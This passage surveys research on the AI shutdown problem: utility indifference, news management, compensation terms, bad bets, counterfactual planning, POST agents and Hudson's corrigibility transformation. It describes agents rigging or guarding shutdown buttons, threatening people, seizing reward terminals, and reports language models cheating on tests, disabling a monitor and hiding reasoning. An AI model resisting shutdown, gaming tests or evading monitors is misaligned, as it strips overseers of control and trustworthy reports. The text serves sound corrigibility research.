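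By the same reasoning, the agent would prefer much longer odds, since it could arrange a press in every case except the one it likes best. It would dismantle an arm that pressed the button on heads. If it expected its programmers to shut it down after what it considered good news, it would have a reason to change the programmers. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might commit to doing damage whenever it got bad news, so that humans would press the button for it.

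Soares and colleagues compare this with evidential decision theory, which rates an action by how good the news of having taken it would be. The philosopher David Lewis criticised that theory as "an irrational policy of managing the news".

"Believes nobody will press the button" can mean two things. The agent may be certain that the button will stay up and accept everything that follows from this. If an arm is set to press the button on tails, the coin must then land heads. An agent that conditions on "not pressed" reasons this way and values the arm at 10. Alternatively, the agent may believe that the button is disconnected. It then expects the arm to press the button on tails with no effect, so it still gives heads a probability of one half, values the arm at 5, and won't give up any utility to build it.

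Both agents would write construction software that ignores shutdown, since neither expects a shutdown command to reach the machines. This neglect of subsystems therefore comes from disregarding shutdown in any form. The arm has a different cause, which is that the agent conditions on an event it can arrange. Soares and colleagues suggested that counterfactual reasoning might solve the problem of the arm. *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* describes one way, in which a hidden mechanism very rarely stops the button from going down and the agent's normal goal counts only in those worlds. Pushing the button has no effect in those worlds, so the agent has no reason to press or protect it, but it may accept bad bets.

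An agent can also manage the news when it gives both goals nonzero weight. Arbital discusses an agent that gives its normal goal a weight of 0.75 and its shutdown goal a weight of 0.25, whatever the real chance of the shutdown button being pressed. This agent could buy a lottery ticket, commit to pressing the button if the ticket lost, and then act as if it had a 75% chance of winning.

### Comparing a loss with a loss

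A commenter on Armstrong's 2010 post *AI indifference through utility manipulation* had already raised a version of this objection. An agent indifferent to its own death could play a lottery with a 1% chance of gaining 99 and a 99% chance of losing 1, and arrange to be killed if it lost. The lottery's expected value is zero. But the agent survives only if it wins, and indifference appears to make its death worth 99 too.

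Armstrong replied that his construction compares only worlds with the same history up to the random event X. If the agent loses the lottery and triggers the detonator, X determines whether the explosives go off, but the agent has a losing ticket either way. Its compensation for dying is therefore the value of surviving with that losing ticket. The commenter accepted this.

The same comparison applies to the arm. Suppose a random event very occasionally blocks the signal from the button. When the coin lands tails and the arm presses the button, the agent is compensated with the value of a world where the coin landed tails and the signal was blocked, which is 0. The arm is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. In the *Corrigibility* model, by contrast, the coin and the button form a single observation and f depends only on the first action, so the agent receives the value of heads as compensation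 for tails.

*Indifference utility functions* gives a compensating term that makes the safer comparison explicit:

$$C = E(u \mid \text{press, change fails}) - E(v \mid \text{press, change succeeds}).$$

Both expectations are conditional on a press. With the arm in place, the button is pressed only after tails, so the first expectation is 0 and the arm is again worth 5. An agent manages the news if its compensation depends on a comparison between pressed and unpressed worlds and it can decide which outcomes fall into each group, but compensation alone does not make it do so.

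### Replacing an event the agent can rig

Builders can also make the agent's reward depend on an event that the agent cannot influence. Armstrong and O'Rourke do this for the concert robot that gave everyone a wristband so that it could serve more drinks. Under their "policy counterfactual", the reward for serving a drink depends on whether the guest would have a wristband if the robot had asked everybody for identification, rather than on whether the guest actually has one. Only guests who are of age would pass, so the probability of this new event is the probability that the guest is of age. The robot can learn about this probability but cannot change it by handing out wristbands.

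The robot now gains 1 for serving a guest who is of age and loses 1 for serving one who is not, so it serves those it thinks are old enough. It also no longer has a reason to be generous with wristbands, so it decides who gets one by appearance. Giving one to a young-looking guest has a 2 in 300 chance of a penalty from the human checks, compared with 1 in 300 for refusing.

The default policy used to define the event can be a bad one. The robot loses a point each time it asks for identification, and the default policy in the paper averages −1 point per guest. The robot only has to work out what would have happened under this policy, not follow it. It uses its observations to estimate the starting state of the world, then predicts the result of the default policy from there. The calculation leaves out the robot's later actions, so the event is unriggable.

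Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that this method does not suit events that humans want to use to control the agent. For example, suppose the default policy is to do nothing, and the agent switches to its shutdown goal only if the operators would have pressed a shutdown button under that policy. If the agent starts something dangerous and the operators press the button, its reward still favours carrying on, because they would not have pressed it had the agent done nothing. The agent therefore has no reason to manipulate the button, but pressing it no longer makes the agent stop.

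### Compensation the agent has no reason to keep

The 2017 paper uses compensation again when a change of goal takes effect in the real world. An agent that switches from reward R to reward R′ receives a one-off compensatory reward equal to the most it could have expected under R, minus what it expects under R′. If the concert robot is first rewarded only for its wristband decisions and then switches to its reward for drinks, the compensatory reward cancels whatever it would gain from extra wristbands. The robot therefore gives out wristbands by appearance and later serves anyone who has one.

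But the authors admit that such a compensatory reward "isn't stable", because an agent that deleted it would neither gain nor lose expected reward. They suggest subtracting only a fraction 1 − ε of the expected value of R′, with ε small, which leaves the agent with a small stake in its future goal.

The same change would help with the construction software. If ε is 1%, the agent's total after a press is 99 with the software that halts on command and 100 − 10 = 90 with the software that ignores shutdown. The agent would choose the halting software whenever the chance of a press was above 10%. But it would no longer be fully indifferent to the button. If the machines were already running the software that ignores shutdown, a press would lower the agent's total by 10 points, so it would have a reason to prevent one.

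## Bad bets and later designs

In Armstrong's own version of indifference, the agent's change of goal depends on a random event it cannot influence. This stops it from managing the news. But it still acts on probabilities it knows to be wrong, so anyone who uses the right ones can win money by betting against it.

### A bet that the signal will fail

Armstrong pointed out to one of his co-authors on *Corrigibility* that the paper's formula differed from his, and the co-author worked out how Armstrong's version would behave in the paper's three-step model. Let s be 1 if someone presses the shutdown button and 0 if nobody does. Let x be 1 if the signal from the button gets through, as it nearly always does, and 0 if random noise blocks it. The agent switches from its normal utility u to its shutdown utility v only if s and x are both 1. It then also receives the compensating term from *Indifference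 utility functions*, so it values a press that works exactly as it values a press that fails. Suppose the chance of a press is one half and noise blocks one signal in a million. The agent then chooses its first action using these probabilities:

| Case | True probability | Probability the agent acts on |
|---|---|---|
| No press | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Press, signal gets through | 0.4999995 | 0 |
| Press, signal blocked | 0.0000005 | 0.5 |

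The co-author could see no way for this agent to manage the news, but did not know whether anyone could prove it impossible. The proof looks short within this model. If x is independent of everything else, moving probability from the second row to the third doesn't change the odds of any coin toss or lottery, so no arrangement of arms and buttons can make a ticket look better than it is. But the proof depends on that independence. If the agent could build a device that forced the signal through whenever its ticket lost, it would press the button and treat the ticket as a certain winner.

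The agent will, however, make bad bets on x itself. For example, it might offer to press its own shutdown button, pay a trader 100 if the signal gets through, and collect 1,000 if noise blocks it. The trader's expected gain is 99.9989, which is also the agent's true expected loss. But the agent acts as if noise will certainly block the signal, so it values the deal at 1,000. The compensating term makes this valuation consistent by crediting the agent with 1,000 in the worlds where it has actually lost 100. In practice, the signal gets through, the agent shuts down, and its owners lose 100.

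The deal also gives the agent a reason to press its own button. It still gains nothing by tampering with the signal, but pressing the button now brings a bet it values highly. An outsider could therefore get the agent to shut itself down just by offering to bet with it.

As the equivalence implies, an agent would accept the same deal if it falsely believed the signal would fail. Smaller distortions lead to smaller losses. The earlier agent with doubled utilities and P(X) = 0.2 would pay up to about 33 for a ticket that is worth 20 and returns 100 if X happens. An agent that gives no weight to the worlds without X would pay almost 100 for it, however unlikely X was.

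Armstrong's agent is supposed to behave like a pure u-maximiser until its goal changes, and a pure u-maximiser would readily bet that it will never start maximising v, so these bets could be defended as part of the design. But a u-maximiser whose goal could not change would win the bet, whereas this agent knows that it will almost certainly lose.

### Two conditions that conflict

A short proof shows that the trouble with bets is more general. It concerns a utility function U, an event, and two conditions on the agent's preferences. Under the first, "sane pure bets", if two actions make the event equally likely, the agent must prefer the one with the higher expected utility. Under the second, "weak indifference", if one action has the higher expected utility both when the event happens and when it doesn't, the agent must prefer that action, however the two actions affect the event's probability.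 Without this second condition, the agent might give up utility in both cases just to make the event more or less likely.

Suppose that Northland and Southland are at war, and an agent can send a courier to either country with a bet on either side. A winning bet is worth 1. The courier is a peacemaker, and the country he visits surrenders nine times out of ten. He charges 0.1 for carrying a bet against the country he visits.

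| Action | Chance that Northland wins | Utility if Northland wins | Utility if Southland wins | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NN: to Northland, bet on Northland | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| NS: to Northland, bet on Southland | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| SS: to Southland, bet on Southland | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| SN: to Southland, bet on Northland | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |

Sane pure bets requires the agent to prefer NS to NN, since both make a Northland victory equally likely and NS is worth more. Weak indifference requires it to prefer SS to NS, because SS saves the fee whoever wins. The same two conditions also require it to prefer SN to SS and NN to SN, so its preferences are circular.

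The proof assumes that preferences should not be circular and that both conditions must hold in every possible decision. One can build a similar case for any utility function that ranks some outcome above another. Letting the agent toss a coin between NS and SN would avoid favouring either country, but that suits the agent only because it values the two equally.

The agent in *Corrigibility* satisfies weak indifference with respect to the shutdown button, so it must fail the other condition. It would accept a bet that creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if somebody does, even if the bet is in a sealed box and cannot affect the button.

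But the proof does not cover every indifference method, because it requires an event whose probability the agent can change. If the event is unriggable, an action that is better in both cases also has the higher expected utility, so an ordinary maximiser satisfies both conditions. The proof therefore doesn't explain why Armstrong's agent makes bad bets on x. The agent makes them because it gives no weight to the worlds where the signal gets through. It fails weak indifference with respect to the button, which it can influence, because it would pay a small sum to press the button and win the trader's bet.

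Builders also probably should not want sane pure bets in every case. An AI might be able to raise human intelligence through careful trials, or faster with a virus that also makes people love the AI. Nobody will press the shutdown button with either method. The condition accounts for how likely a press is but not why, so it favours the virus, which works faster.

### Editing the world in which the agent plans

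Later designs change other parts of the agent. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) edits the model the agent plans with and leaves the reward function and the learned predictions unchanged. The agent learns how the real world works, builds a "planning world" that differs from it in a chosen way, finds the best action there, and then takes that action in the real world.

For a stop button, the planning world is one in which pressing the button has no effect. The agent can foresee that someone will press the button, but it plans as if it will keep working afterwards, so it has no direct reason to guard the button. In reality, a separate rule halts the agent after a press, after a set time, or if its expected reward rises above a limit, which may mean it has suddenly become much more powerful.

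Suppose an agent has an input terminal through which people can correct its reward function. It can either make 10 paperclips or type in a new reward function that gives a reward of 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ whatever happens. If the agent plans in an accurate model, it will seize the terminal, and will fight people for it even if its chance of winning is only 1%. In Holtman's planning world, the agent scores all future steps with its current reward function, so it gains nothing by typing in a new one and makes paperclips.

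This agent behaves exactly like one that Holtman built earlier with indifference methods. The earlier agent needed a complicated balancing term in its reward function, and dense proofs to establish its safety properties. In the new design, one can see most of these properties by checking which arrows in a diagram lead to the reward. Since the behaviour is the same, the new design therefore has the same faults. For example, an agent that plans as if the stop button did nothing would correctly judge how likely a press is, but would still lose a bet that it will be running tomorrow.

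Holtman acknowledges that the design can still fail. The agent might plan to threaten people until they help it make paperclips, and find that the threats work better if it first blocks access to the button. It might also take the input terminal apart for scrap metal, because it is indifferent only to the terminal's signal and still has a use for the material. Holtman suggests keeping the terminal far from the factory and giving the agent cheaper metal nearby.

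### Ignoring the chances of early shutdown

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves that an agent can have a reason to control its shutdown button under conditions weaker than expected utility maximisation. He also proves that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to control the button later.

Thornley's way out is to give up the assumption that an agent can rank any two outcomes. The proposal is called POST, for "preferences only between same-length trajectories". A trajectory is the sequence of the agent's states and actions up to its shutdown. A POST-agent may prefer one ten-step trajectory to another, but it never prefers a ten-step trajectory to a twenty-step one or the reverse, however good or bad either becomes. With some further conditions, it chooses the action a that maximises

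$$\sum_{\ell} w_\ell\, E[u \mid \text{length } \ell;\, a],$$

where the weights w are fixed. An ordinary maximiser would use the probability of each length given the action instead. The POST-agent behaves as if it could not affect when it shuts down.

Suppose an agent can allow shutdown or spend 1 point resisting it, and gives early and late shutdown equal weight:

| | Utility if shutdown is early | Utility if shutdown is late | Chance that it is late | Expected utility | Value to the POST-agent |
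|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 10 | 30 | 0.1 | 12 | 20 |
| Resist | 9 | 29 | 0.9 | 27 | 19 |

An ordinary maximiser resists shutdown, while the POST-agent allows it because it would lose a point by resisting in either case. This is another form of weak indifference, so the POST-agent must sometimes make bad bets. Suppose it can earn $1 honestly or steal $2, and will earn another $100 if it is still running afterwards. It has a 99% chance of still running if it works honestly and a 1% chance if it steals. The expected return is $100 for honest work and $3 for theft, but the agent steals because theft pays $1 more whether shutdown is early or late. However, it will not resist when its owners shut it down and retrain it to care about the law.

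*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) compares this reasoning to a tax dodger's. The dodger would be richer for not paying whether or not he goes to jail, so he concludes that he should not pay, forgetting that not paying makes jail more likely. The comparison concerns agents that Cullen and colleagues trained to vary the length of their games at random in gridworlds, which are simple games on a grid. If a game lasts two steps and pressing a button adds three more, such an agent presses the button about half the time, even if the longer game offers thousands of extra coins. Thorstad considers this a large sacrifice for safety. Some of that sacrifice seems hard to avoid, since an agent that always chose the longer game for the coins would also have a reason to delay its shutdown.

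Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, also objects that these agents treat a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were guaranteed. For example, an agent may receive a shutdown command that has a one-in-a-million chance of failing. It can save its files, worth 1 if it shuts down, or start a project worth 100 if it survives. If it gives shutdown and survival equal weight, it starts the project. Its builders could give survival less weight, but that weight would then be too low when nobody wanted to shut the agent down.

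The defence of POST is mainly that resisting shutdown nearly always takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could have used for its goals, and that a POST-agent will not give these up merely to run for longer. This addresses the worry that the agent will fight the shutdown command, but not what it might do in its last minute before shutting down.

POST-agents can also manage the news. Suppose a coin toss brings good or bad news. After bad news, the agent always runs for a long time and earns 2. After good news, its operators shut it down early 80% of the time and it earns 2. The other 20% of the time, it runs for a long time and earns 5. Its long runs therefore earn 2.5 on average. If it first builds a robot that cuts the chance of early shutdown after good news to 20%, its long runs earn 3.33 on average and early shutdown still earns 2, so it builds the robot.

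The reply is again that such schemes reduce the agent's utility. If building the robot lowers utility by 1, the agent's prospects fall to 1 for early shutdown and 2.33 for late, so it doesn't build the robot. It must also commit itself before the toss, because once it knows the result, resisting only lowers its utility. And since it won't give up extra utility for secrecy, its operators should be able to spot the robot and step in. These points reduce the problem but don't remove it, because with equal weights the agent still builds any robot that lowers its utility by less than about 0.42.

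### Rewarding actions as if the agent refused updates

Hudson's own design starts by giving the agent something that most safety proposals try to take away, a free way to refuse shutdown and other updates to its goal. An agent that can refuse at no cost has no reason to spend anything on blocking the request. The designers then reward each action as if the agent had refused, whether or not it does, and add a small bonus δ for accepting:

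$$R_C(s, a_i) = Q(s, a_0) + \delta \cdot [i = 1].$$

Here a is the action itself, i is 1 if the agent accepts updates and 0 if it refuses them, and Q is the total reward it could expect under its original goal. The bracket equals 1 when i = 1 and 0 otherwise. The agent cares only about this immediate reward, which it receives after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so it cannot gain by tampering with the reward later.

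Suppose a robot has to reach a target and may receive a shutdown request on the way. It can go straight there or make a detour to disable the requests. With a bonus of 1, its options might look like this:

| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight, refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Disable requests first, refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Disable requests first, accept | 9 | 10 |
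| Go straight, accept requests | 3 | 11 |

The robot now goes straight to the target and shuts down if someone asks it to. Hudson proves that the transformed agent performs as well as the original up to the first request, and that no other corrigible goal does better by the original goal's standard. An action that blocks requests without making the agent worse off would still be as good as any other, so designers have to make sure that interference leaves it at least slightly worse off.

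The formula contains no utility for the shutdown goal, so the agent cannot gain by making shutdown worse, whereas it could with the compensating term in *Corrigibility*. But Q still describes a future in which the agent refuses to shut down, so the agent would take a bet that it will be running tomorrow and then lose the bet by accepting shutdown. The design also needs a separate safeguard against the agent building machines that ignore shutdown. Hudson penalizes actions that create such machines heavily enough to outweigh any benefit, but this assumes that the designers can list those actions.

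In the first gridworld test, the agent had to cross two tiles that each had a 90% chance of shutting it down. One tile sent official requests, which the agent could refuse unless the experimenters had removed that option, and the other represented unauthorised shutdown. A button could disable each tile. Hudson trained five kinds of agent 64 times each. With both tiles active, the transformed agents accepted an official shutdown in 89% of runs, close to the maximum of 90%, and none of the other kinds did so in more than 10%. Agents that could not refuse disabled the official tile in 62.5% of runs, a detour that free refusal is meant to make pointless. When no official requests were possible, the transformed agents always reached the target.

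The second test measured whether agents would accept a change of goal. The agent collected fruit, and picking a supervised unripe fruit usually triggered an update that would make it collect only ripe ones. Where fruit was plentiful, transformed agents accepted the update about 98% of the time and standard agents about 5%. Agents trained with a large reward for accepting updates did so 96% of the time, but they often passed over ripe fruit next to them to look for an update.

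For language models, Hudson used coding tasks that a model could pass only by exploiting the tests. The instructions warned that a monitor would read the model's reasoning and shut it down before it could submit any code if it planned to cheat. Averaged over three models, the results were:

| Goal in the instructions | Tried to cheat | Disabled the monitor | Tried to hide its reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
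| Pass the tests | 91.7% | not offered | 16.2% |
| Pass the tests, with the option to disable the monitor | 87.0% | 73.4% | 17.3% |
| Transformed version of the same goal | 92.2% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

The drop from 73.4% to 1% is large, but the models only read a description of the transformed goal, so the experiment measures how well they follow that description. Hudson leaves training the goal into a language model to future work. The models also cheated as often as before, because the transformation changes only how an agent responds to correction.
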